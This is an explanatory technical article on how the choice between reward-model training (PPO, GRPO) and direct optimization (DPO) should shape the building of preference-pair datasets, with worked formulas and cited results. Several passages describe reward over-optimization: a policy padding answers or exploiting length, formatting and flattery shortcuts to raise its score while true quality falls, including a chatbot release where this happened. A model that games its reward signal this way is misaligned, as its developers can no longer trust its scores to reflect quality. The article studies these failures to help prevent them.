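# How the choice of preference optimizer should change how comparison data is built

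## Comparison data and the two routes from it to a trained model

Preference training adjusts a language model that can already follow instructions, using judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this stage between supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics.

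Comparison data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response recommends a polite apology and supplies a draft. The rejected response tells the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds that "Professors have to deal with it." The label records only which response is better, not why or by how much. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses may be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison if the label is sound.

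Developers can use such a pair to fit a separate model that scores responses, and then train the language model to write text that scores well. Or they can train the language model directly on the two stored responses.

Both routes use three versions of the language model. The SFT model is the result of supervised fine-tuning, and preference training starts from it. The policy is the model being trained. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model, used to measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

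### From a label to a score

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which connects comparisons to numbers. It supposes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of an annotator choosing response A over response B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the polite answer to the student scores 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, that an annotator will choose the polite answer. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

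To fit the model, the training program starts from the known labels and adjusts the scores to make those labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual label. With the scores above, that loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the polite answer and 1.70 if they chose the curt one.

Treating labels as noisy is reasonable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its trained labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The assumption that one score per response can account for everybody's choices is more doubtful. Zeng and colleagues construct three annotators, each with a consistent ranking of three answers, whose pooled votes form a cycle that no assignment of scores can reproduce: two thirds prefer the first answer to the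 second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first.

### The goal that both routes share

A high score cannot be the only aim. The scorer has a limited range of competence, and a policy free to chase its scores would soon leave that range. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

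The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy π writes. The second is beta, a number that the developer sets, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. One can estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the policy more often produces text that the reference model would seldom produce. It grows comparatively little when the policy stops producing some of what the reference model writes.

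A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the starting model, as a toy case shows. The starting model can give the student only the two answers above, each half the time. The polite answer scores 2.0 and the curt one 0.5, so the average reward is 1.25. With beta at 1, always giving the polite answer raises the reward to 2.0 but adds a divergence penalty of 0.69, for a net value of 1.31. The best policy gives the polite answer 82% of the time, for a net value of 1.51. With beta at 0.1, the best policy gives the curt answer about once in three million attempts.

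The toy case follows an exact rule. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a real language model, the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, which makes the rule very hard to apply as it stands. The reward-model route approaches the ideal policy by trial and correction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the direct route, which avoids computing the sum because it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt.

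### The reward-model route

The reward model is typically a language model, often the SFT model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning that followed used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

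The email pair is not used after this point, and training continues on new text. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the penalty for drift. The program then needs to judge whether the result was good or bad for that prompt. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT used, another network called the critic estimates the expected score at each token (a word or part of one). The advantage is how far the result is above or below that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction since the response was sampled. Then the policy writes new responses and the cycle repeats.

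Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and receive advantages of about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Like PPO, GRPO trains the policy on text that the policy has just written.

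### The direct route

Direct optimizers skip the sampling, the reward model and the critic. The program reads the stored email pair, computes the probability of each response under the policy and the reference model, and adjusts the policy to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley-Terry formula with an implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. This reward is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Later losses such as IPO and KTO change the formula but can train on the same stored text.

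DPO moves the policy towards or away from the stored responses themselves, while PPO uses a reward model trained on the pairs to score what the policy writes later. This difference has large consequences. In the draft to the professor, the bracketed gap is part of the text that DPO's update favours. PPO never trains the policy on that text, so the gap can affect the policy only if the reward model has learned to reward such gaps and the policy then happens to write one. Similarly, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response's remark about professors, whether or not the policy was ever likely to make it, while PPO lowers the probability of whatever poor answers the policy actually produces.

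Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, sent identical pairs down both routes. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on each of five public datasets. PPO came out ahead on all five, by an average of 0.7 points across their benchmarks. Individual skills diverged much more, and in both directions:

| Pairs | Skill | SFT model | After DPO | After PPO |
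|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users vote between anonymous models) | Safety | 91.8 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | Truthfulness | 56.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | Coding | 45.1 | 39.0 | 45.6 |

These results come from a single 13-billion-parameter model in 2024, so the exact figures should not carry much weight today. They still suggest that how good a dataset is depends on the optimizer. Overall, though, the data mattered more than the algorithm. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 on the worst dataset to 61.0 on the best.

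The PPO models also led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that much of the research on preference data relies on. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the tested model's answer. Simply asking a model for more detail can raise its win rate, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to separate the effect of length from that of the model. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

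### On-policy and off-policy pairs

If stored text acts on the policy directly, its source matters. A pair is on-policy if both responses came from the model in training or a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version), and off-policy if they came from other models or from people. Some pairs mix the two. In SPIN, a method Zeng and colleagues describe, the chosen response is always an expert's answer and the rejected one comes from the model itself.

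The term "on-policy" is used inconsistently, which can mislead. In reinforcement learning proper, Lambert explains, on-policy data comes from the most recent version of the policy at each update. People who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for anything from the current family of models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies online DPO, which is close to the strict sense. At every iteration, the current policy writes several candidate responses per prompt, another language model labels pairs of them, and DPO trains on the result. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) instead counts a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small threshold, so a response from a different model can qualify if the reference model might plausibly have written it. This test is arguably more relevant for a direct optimizer, because the loss depends on the probabilities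 of the responses and not on which model wrote them. However, authorship is easier to check, and most experiments vary authorship rather than probability.

Online DPO also shows that being on-policy is a property of the pairs, and that a direct optimizer need not use an old, fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO samples both responses from the reference model, but they recognised that people would want to reuse public datasets, often without access to the model that wrote the responses. For that case, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data. PPO and GRPO update the policy on text it generates itself, whatever the source of the pairs, so off-policy pairs can do harm only through the reward model.

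### What the builder of a dataset decides

Who writes the responses is one of several choices in building comparison data, and a single dataset may mix the options. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data for the open Olmo 3 models. About 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 picking winners and losers. Another 125,000 followed a rule of thumb for pairing better responses with worse ones, and 10,000 covered multi-turn conversations.

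Labels can come from paid annotators, another language model, or votes on public websites. Sometimes a program can supply them, for instance by checking which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is correct. A builder can also construct pairs whose labels are known in advance. Lambert describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asking again without that condition. The first poem becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, both paired with the stricter prompt. The scoring method also makes some difference. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, once with its overall scores and once with the average of its separate scores for each aspect of quality. The resulting models averaged 60.3 and 61.0, respectively.

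The builder also decides the quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, though the label usually doesn't record it. Some early projects had annotators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but reduced the answer to better or worse before training. The builder still controls the gap by choosing which responses to pair. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report treats the gap as the main thing to get right. Olmo 3's developers took completions that the model no longer benefited from imitating and paired them with even worse responses.

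Finally, the two responses may be independent attempts or versions of one text. For example, rewriting the curt reply to the student courteously makes a revised-better pair, with the rewrite as the chosen response. Removing the apology from the polite draft makes a revised-worse pair, with the damaged copy as the rejected response. In both cases the responses share most of their wording, and the label concerns the few phrases that differ.

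## What a reward model needs from its comparisons

Developers fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. For a single pair, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *y*_c is the chosen response and *y*_r the rejected one. Only the difference between the scores matters here, and their arbitrary level does no harm later, because PPO's critic and GRPO's group mean cancel it out.

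The formula doesn't include the policy's probability of producing either response. The update to the reward model would be the same whether a tutor, an older model or a competitor's model wrote the reply to the professor, even if the policy would produce that reply only once in a billion attempts. If the loss were the only consideration, a builder could buy any well-labelled pairs on the market.

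### Where the policy comes back in

Under PPO, the policy's text changes during training, so the reward model can end up scoring responses unlike those in its comparisons. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on prompts and responses unlike those in its training data. Accuracy fell in both cases, and it fell further with unfamiliar responses than with unfamiliar prompts.

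A reward model's errors do more harm under PPO than their average size suggests, because PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, which tend to be ones the reward model overrates. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average are then only 1 point better on average. If the errors have three times the variance of the quality, as they might on unfamiliar text, those responses are only half a point better on average.

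Eventually the score keeps rising while the quality falls, which is called over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. The gold model labels the pairs, another reward model learns from those labels, and the experimenter tracks the gold score as the policy trains against the learned one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the resulting curve as

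$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the gold score is *b* times *d*. To see how sensitive this is, take *a* = 1. With *b* = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8, when the KL divergence is about 20. With *b* = 0.3, it peaks at 3.1, and the policy can drift to a divergence of about 106 first. In the 2022 experiments with reinforcement learning, which used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, a single value of *a* fitted reward models of every size, and only *b* varied.

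More pairs from the SFT model would not necessarily solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited pairs from the SFT model, it learns the best approximation it can for that model's text. A different approximation would generally be better for text from a policy that training has changed, so what the pairs cover matters as well as how many there are.

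### Coverage of the text that the policy will reach

Coverage is the extent to which the data includes the kinds of response that the trained policy will produce. The most informative experiment on it comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They built five training sets from UltraFeedback prompts. In each set, some share of the prompts came with two responses from the policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, and the rest kept UltraFeedback's responses from other models. A high-quality reward model supplied all the labels. The resulting reward models differed as follows:

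| Prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

A mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs looks best here. Going from 75% to 100% on-policy pairs raises accuracy on the policy's own responses by 0.4 points but lowers accuracy on responses from other sources by 10 points. That loss matters because the policy will shift during training, though not necessarily towards text like UltraFeedback's.

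Reward variance measures how much the scores differ among responses that the policy is likely to write to the same prompt. If the scores are nearly the same, PPO gets only a weak training signal, even if they rank the responses correctly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles it. They also made a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses very similar scores. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did.

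Across six reward models, the policy's true improvement after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The negative sign means little with only six models, one of which was the artificial model. High variance is also not enough by itself. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tried on several policies, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with that score.

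The model that a reward model is trained from also affects PPO results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 different reward models in *RewardBench 2*. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Nine competent reward models built on Tulu 3 checkpoints raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but had different post-training. They raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4, even though they had the highest scores of all 17 on RewardBench 2, the paper's test of reward-model accuracy.

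The pairs cannot explain this gap, since one of the three Llama-based models had trained on the same mixture as six of the nine. The Llama-based models could also judge Tulu's initial text. They gave the best results when Malik and colleagues tried best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes several responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Their weakness appeared only under PPO, which suggests that they misjudged text that the policy began to write during training. Three runs are few, but the gap persisted under a weaker KL penalty.

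Two more reward models did start from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 pairs whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs did no such harm, so the damage came from leaving out the Tulu pairs. The missing prompts may not be the only reason, because the Tulu pairs also include some of the SFT model's own responses.

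These results suggest initializing the reward model from the policy's lineage and training it on the prompts that PPO will use. The pairs can come from many models, as long as the policy is one of them.

### Hard pairs and easy pairs

The loss also determines how much each pair affects training. Its gradient on the score difference has size 1 − σ(*r*_c − *r*_r), which is the probability the reward model currently assigns to the rejected response being better. If the chosen response leads by 5 points, the pair has a weight of 0.007. If the scores are equal, the weight is 0.5, and if the rejected response leads by 1.5, it is 0.82. Pairs with obvious contrasts therefore soon contribute almost no gradient, and a reward model trained only on them learns to identify bad responses but not to rank decent ones, which PPO needs it to do.

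Hard pairs should be difficult for the reward model but clear to the annotator. When both find a pair difficult, the label is mostly noise. If the true difference in score is 0.2, annotators pick the better response 55% of the time, and identifying it reliably would take about 400 independent labels. The best hard pairs have a definite answer that is easy to miss, such as a factual error deep in a fluent paragraph. When Malik and colleagues built their test of factual accuracy, reward models had more trouble detecting errors that language models had made naturally than errors made on instruction.

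Easy pairs are still useful because, if every pair contains two competent answers, the loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of gibberish, endless repetition or replies in the wrong language. The policy may produce such replies during PPO, and one accidental high score is enough to reinforce them. Easy pairs quickly lose their weight in the loss, so a modest number should be enough to keep the scores of such replies low.

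### Labels that surface features cannot predict

Annotators choose a response for its content, but the reward model can use any feature that predicts their choice. Suppose the longer response wins in 70% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only which response is longer would minimize its loss by scoring the longer one log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher. If longer responses won equally often in a held-out set, the model would be right 70% of the time, which would seem reasonably accurate. PPO could then gain those 0.85 points by padding every answer.

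Besides length, the best-known case, Lambert also lists formatting habits, flattery, and a tendency for a response's opening words to decide the preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models whose preference flips when someone edits the responses without changing their meaning. The policy can inherit such weaknesses. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared policies trained by PPO with the same data and settings but different reward models. Reward models that were better at ranking substance above style produced policies with less stylistic bias.

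A builder can remove some of these shortcuts before training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers filtered out pairs based on how much the responses differed in length and number of emojis. They also compared how often particular features, including stock phrases such as "I feel like", appeared in chosen and rejected responses, and updated the list of features as new patterns appeared in the model's responses. Filtering can discard useful comparisons, since some long answers win because they contain more of what the user needed. A less drastic option is to keep such pairs and add others in which the shorter answer wins.

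### Fresh pairs as the policy moves

The policy changes during training, so the comparisons gradually stop covering the responses it produces. The direct remedy is to collect pairs in rounds: train a reward model, train the policy against it, have people label new pairs sampled from the improved policy, and repeat.

In an early example, Anthropic updated both its reward model and its policy about once a week with fresh human feedback (Bai et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Meta later collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023). In the Llama 2 data, annotators rated many more pairs as nearly tied and fewer as clearly different as the sampled models improved. Comparisons from later rounds are therefore more relevant to the current policy but often noisier. Sampling responses from several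 checkpoints, or from more than one model, can restore some contrast between them.

Buying human labels this way takes planning. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. Teams often discard much of the early data while they settle the instructions. If the policy has not improved by the last weeks, they have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model they do not trust.

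CharacterFlywheel is a recent large-scale example. Meta developed 15 versions of its characters, starting in January 2024. In each cycle, the developers sampled recent conversations, had annotators rank alternative responses, retrained the reward models and trained a new policy. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long randomized tests.

The exception, version 12, shows over-optimization in a real product. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, the figure was 43.7%. In the randomized test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then capped the win rate under the reward model at 65%, and the next three versions did better. The cap is based on a handful of releases, and engagement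 is a questionable measure of quality. But a large gain on familiar prompts together with a loss on others should be a warning sign in other projects too.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) shortens the cycle much further. Its algorithm alternates between updating the reward model on a simulated annotator's new choices and updating the policy. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly, without a reward model. Their best result with this method was somewhat better than training on a fixed dataset, but not competitive with the version that kept a reward model.

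However, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that fresh samples drawn in the ordinary way may never include the best response if the policy gives it a very small probability. Annotators then never see that response, and the reward model does not learn its value. A builder can add responses from a stronger model or a person, because the reward-model loss can be computed on text from any source. The policy still has to write something similar before PPO can reinforce it.

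### Correcting for drift without new labels

Rounds of labelling are slow, so several groups have tried to get more from old pairs. Ackermann and colleagues reweight them. When the policy has changed from π₁, the model that wrote the pairs, to πᵢ, each pair's loss receives the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write get more weight, and the others get less. Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs, and repeated the process. In a summarization task with Pythia 1B, using a larger reward model in place of a human judge, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the corrected version. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the corresponding rates were 80.5% and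 89.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at 3 to 4 points.

The reweighting itself probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The method also updates the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary wildly, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. Even a pair that had become e^100 times as probable would count only about 10% more.

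This method requires computing each response's probability under the model that wrote it, which is simple for pairs from a saved SFT checkpoint and usually impossible for human-written text or a pool of commercial models. Other methods avoid the weights. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model trained on off-policy pairs and keeps adapting it to the policy's current responses during PPO. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at each step using a group of responses the policy has just written. Such methods can make better use of the judgments already in the data, but a person may still have to notice new kinds of mistakes.

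### What more comparisons buy

Ivison and colleagues tested two obvious changes, a bigger reward model and a broader set of comparisons. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture that added five other datasets. They first tested each reward model directly, on the older benchmark RewardBench and with best-of-N sampling from 16 responses. Then they used each one to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

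| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

All three upgrades did better than the first reward model on both direct tests. But only the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback alone improved the policy's overall average. The gain was 0.6 points, mostly from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The broader data lowered the average at both sizes, although with the 70B model it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5 points. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with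 worse results after reinforcement learning.

The mixture added noisier sources, such as votes on Stack Exchange, and was not designed to target the responses this policy would write, so its results are not evidence against all additional data. The prompts used for PPO also limited how much a better reward model could help. When Ivison and colleagues switched to prompts from GSM8K's training set, the policy reached 62% on GSM8K with a 70B reward model, up from 46% before PPO. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with prompts from outside UltraFeedback.

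Even clean comparisons from a relevant source bring quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, the best of *n* responses lies about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean. With *M* comparisons, one can learn about at most 2*M* responses, so the logarithm of *M* limits the gain. Picking the best of *n* also moves the policy by a divergence of roughly log *n*, which is why *K* sets a matching limit.

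To test the law, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. It implies that going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 11%, but only if the developer also lets the policy drift further. If *K* is already the tighter limit, the extra 270,000 labels add nothing. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and a related reweighting method, so PPO may not follow the curve exactly. When the dataset is small, more data can still change which optimizer is preferable. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization task, DPO did better than PPO when comparisons were scarce but worse when they were plentiful.

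The proof of the law assumes that the builder chooses all the pairs without any information about which responses are good. Repeated rounds break that assumption, because each new batch comes from a policy that earlier labels have improved. The logarithm therefore limits the gain from collecting ten times as many pairs from the same SFT model, but it doesn't set the same limit when the builder collects them over several rounds.

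## How DPO turns each pair into a change in the model

For each response in a pair, DPO's loss uses only the probability under the policy and the probability under the reference model. The reward-model loss does not depend on how likely the policy is to produce either response.

### From the shared objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the goal that both routes share, the average reward minus the KL penalty. For one prompt, the ideal policy is

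$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the rule from the toy case of the polite and curt answers, with Z(*x*) as the sum that rescales the probabilities. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for *r* and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

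The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*.

Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing Z(*x*) by reading the formula backwards, as a statement about the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's score from the other's, so β log Z(*x*) cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of the unknown π\* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

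$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The two terms inside the brackets are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. Dropping Z(*x*) loses nothing in principle, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt predict the same choices and have the same ideal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every set of reward functions related in this way includes one of the implicit form. Their proof assumes a policy that can assign any probability to any response, which a real network cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a real network's implicit rewards are only a subset of all possible rewards.

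### One pair, worked through

Differentiating the loss shows what a pair does to the policy's parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Here *r̂*_c and *r̂*_r are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The term in brackets pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength. The factor in front is the weight, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order.

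Suppose beta is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log of the probability ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474, and the weight is σ(−0.5), or 0.378. Beta times the weight is 0.038, which scales the gradient of each response's log probability before the learning rate is applied.

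At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, even if the policy would never have written the rejected response. The weight also falls slowly. When training a reward model, a pair's weight falls to 0.007 once the chosen response scores 5 points above the rejected one. In DPO with beta at 0.1, the same drop requires the two log-ratios to be 50 apart, which means that the odds of the policy writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^50.

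The loss fixes none of the individual probabilities. These three outcomes all have the same margin, loss and weight:

| Outcome | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Chosen probability | Rejected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They part | +2 | −3 | × 7.4 | × 0.05 |
| Both rise | +6 | +1 | × 403 | × 2.7 |
| Both fall | −4 | −9 | × 0.018 | × 0.00012 |

The last row can occur despite the penalty for drift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses stored in the dataset. At that objective's optimum, every stored response, chosen or rejected, has at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high. This condition is easy to meet because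 a dataset usually holds only two responses per prompt.

### Likelihood displacement

The case in the last row is common in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss goes down as it should, but the chosen responses become less probable, and the lost probability goes to other text.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogue comparisons. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected ones from −259 to −437. Production models aren't trained this way, but chosen responses also lose probability under milder schedules. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four passes, 99.63% of the chosen responses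 that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass. The model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four, although that alone doesn't show that displacement caused the decline. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of the chosen response rose briefly under DPO and then fell.

It seems odd that a step that pushes the chosen response up can lower it. The reason is that the two responses share parameters. Let *g*_c and *g*_r be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along *g*_c − *g*_r, and the log-probabilities change in proportion to

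$$\text{chosen: } \|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2$$

If the chosen response's log-probability has a gradient of length 1, the rejected one's has length 2, and their dot product is 1.6, the chosen log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4. Both fall, while the gap between them widens by 1.8. If the lengths are swapped, the changes are +2.4 and +0.6, so both rise. When the dot product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen log-probability rises and the rejected one falls, as intended. If every response had its own parameter, a small step would always raise the chosen log-probability.

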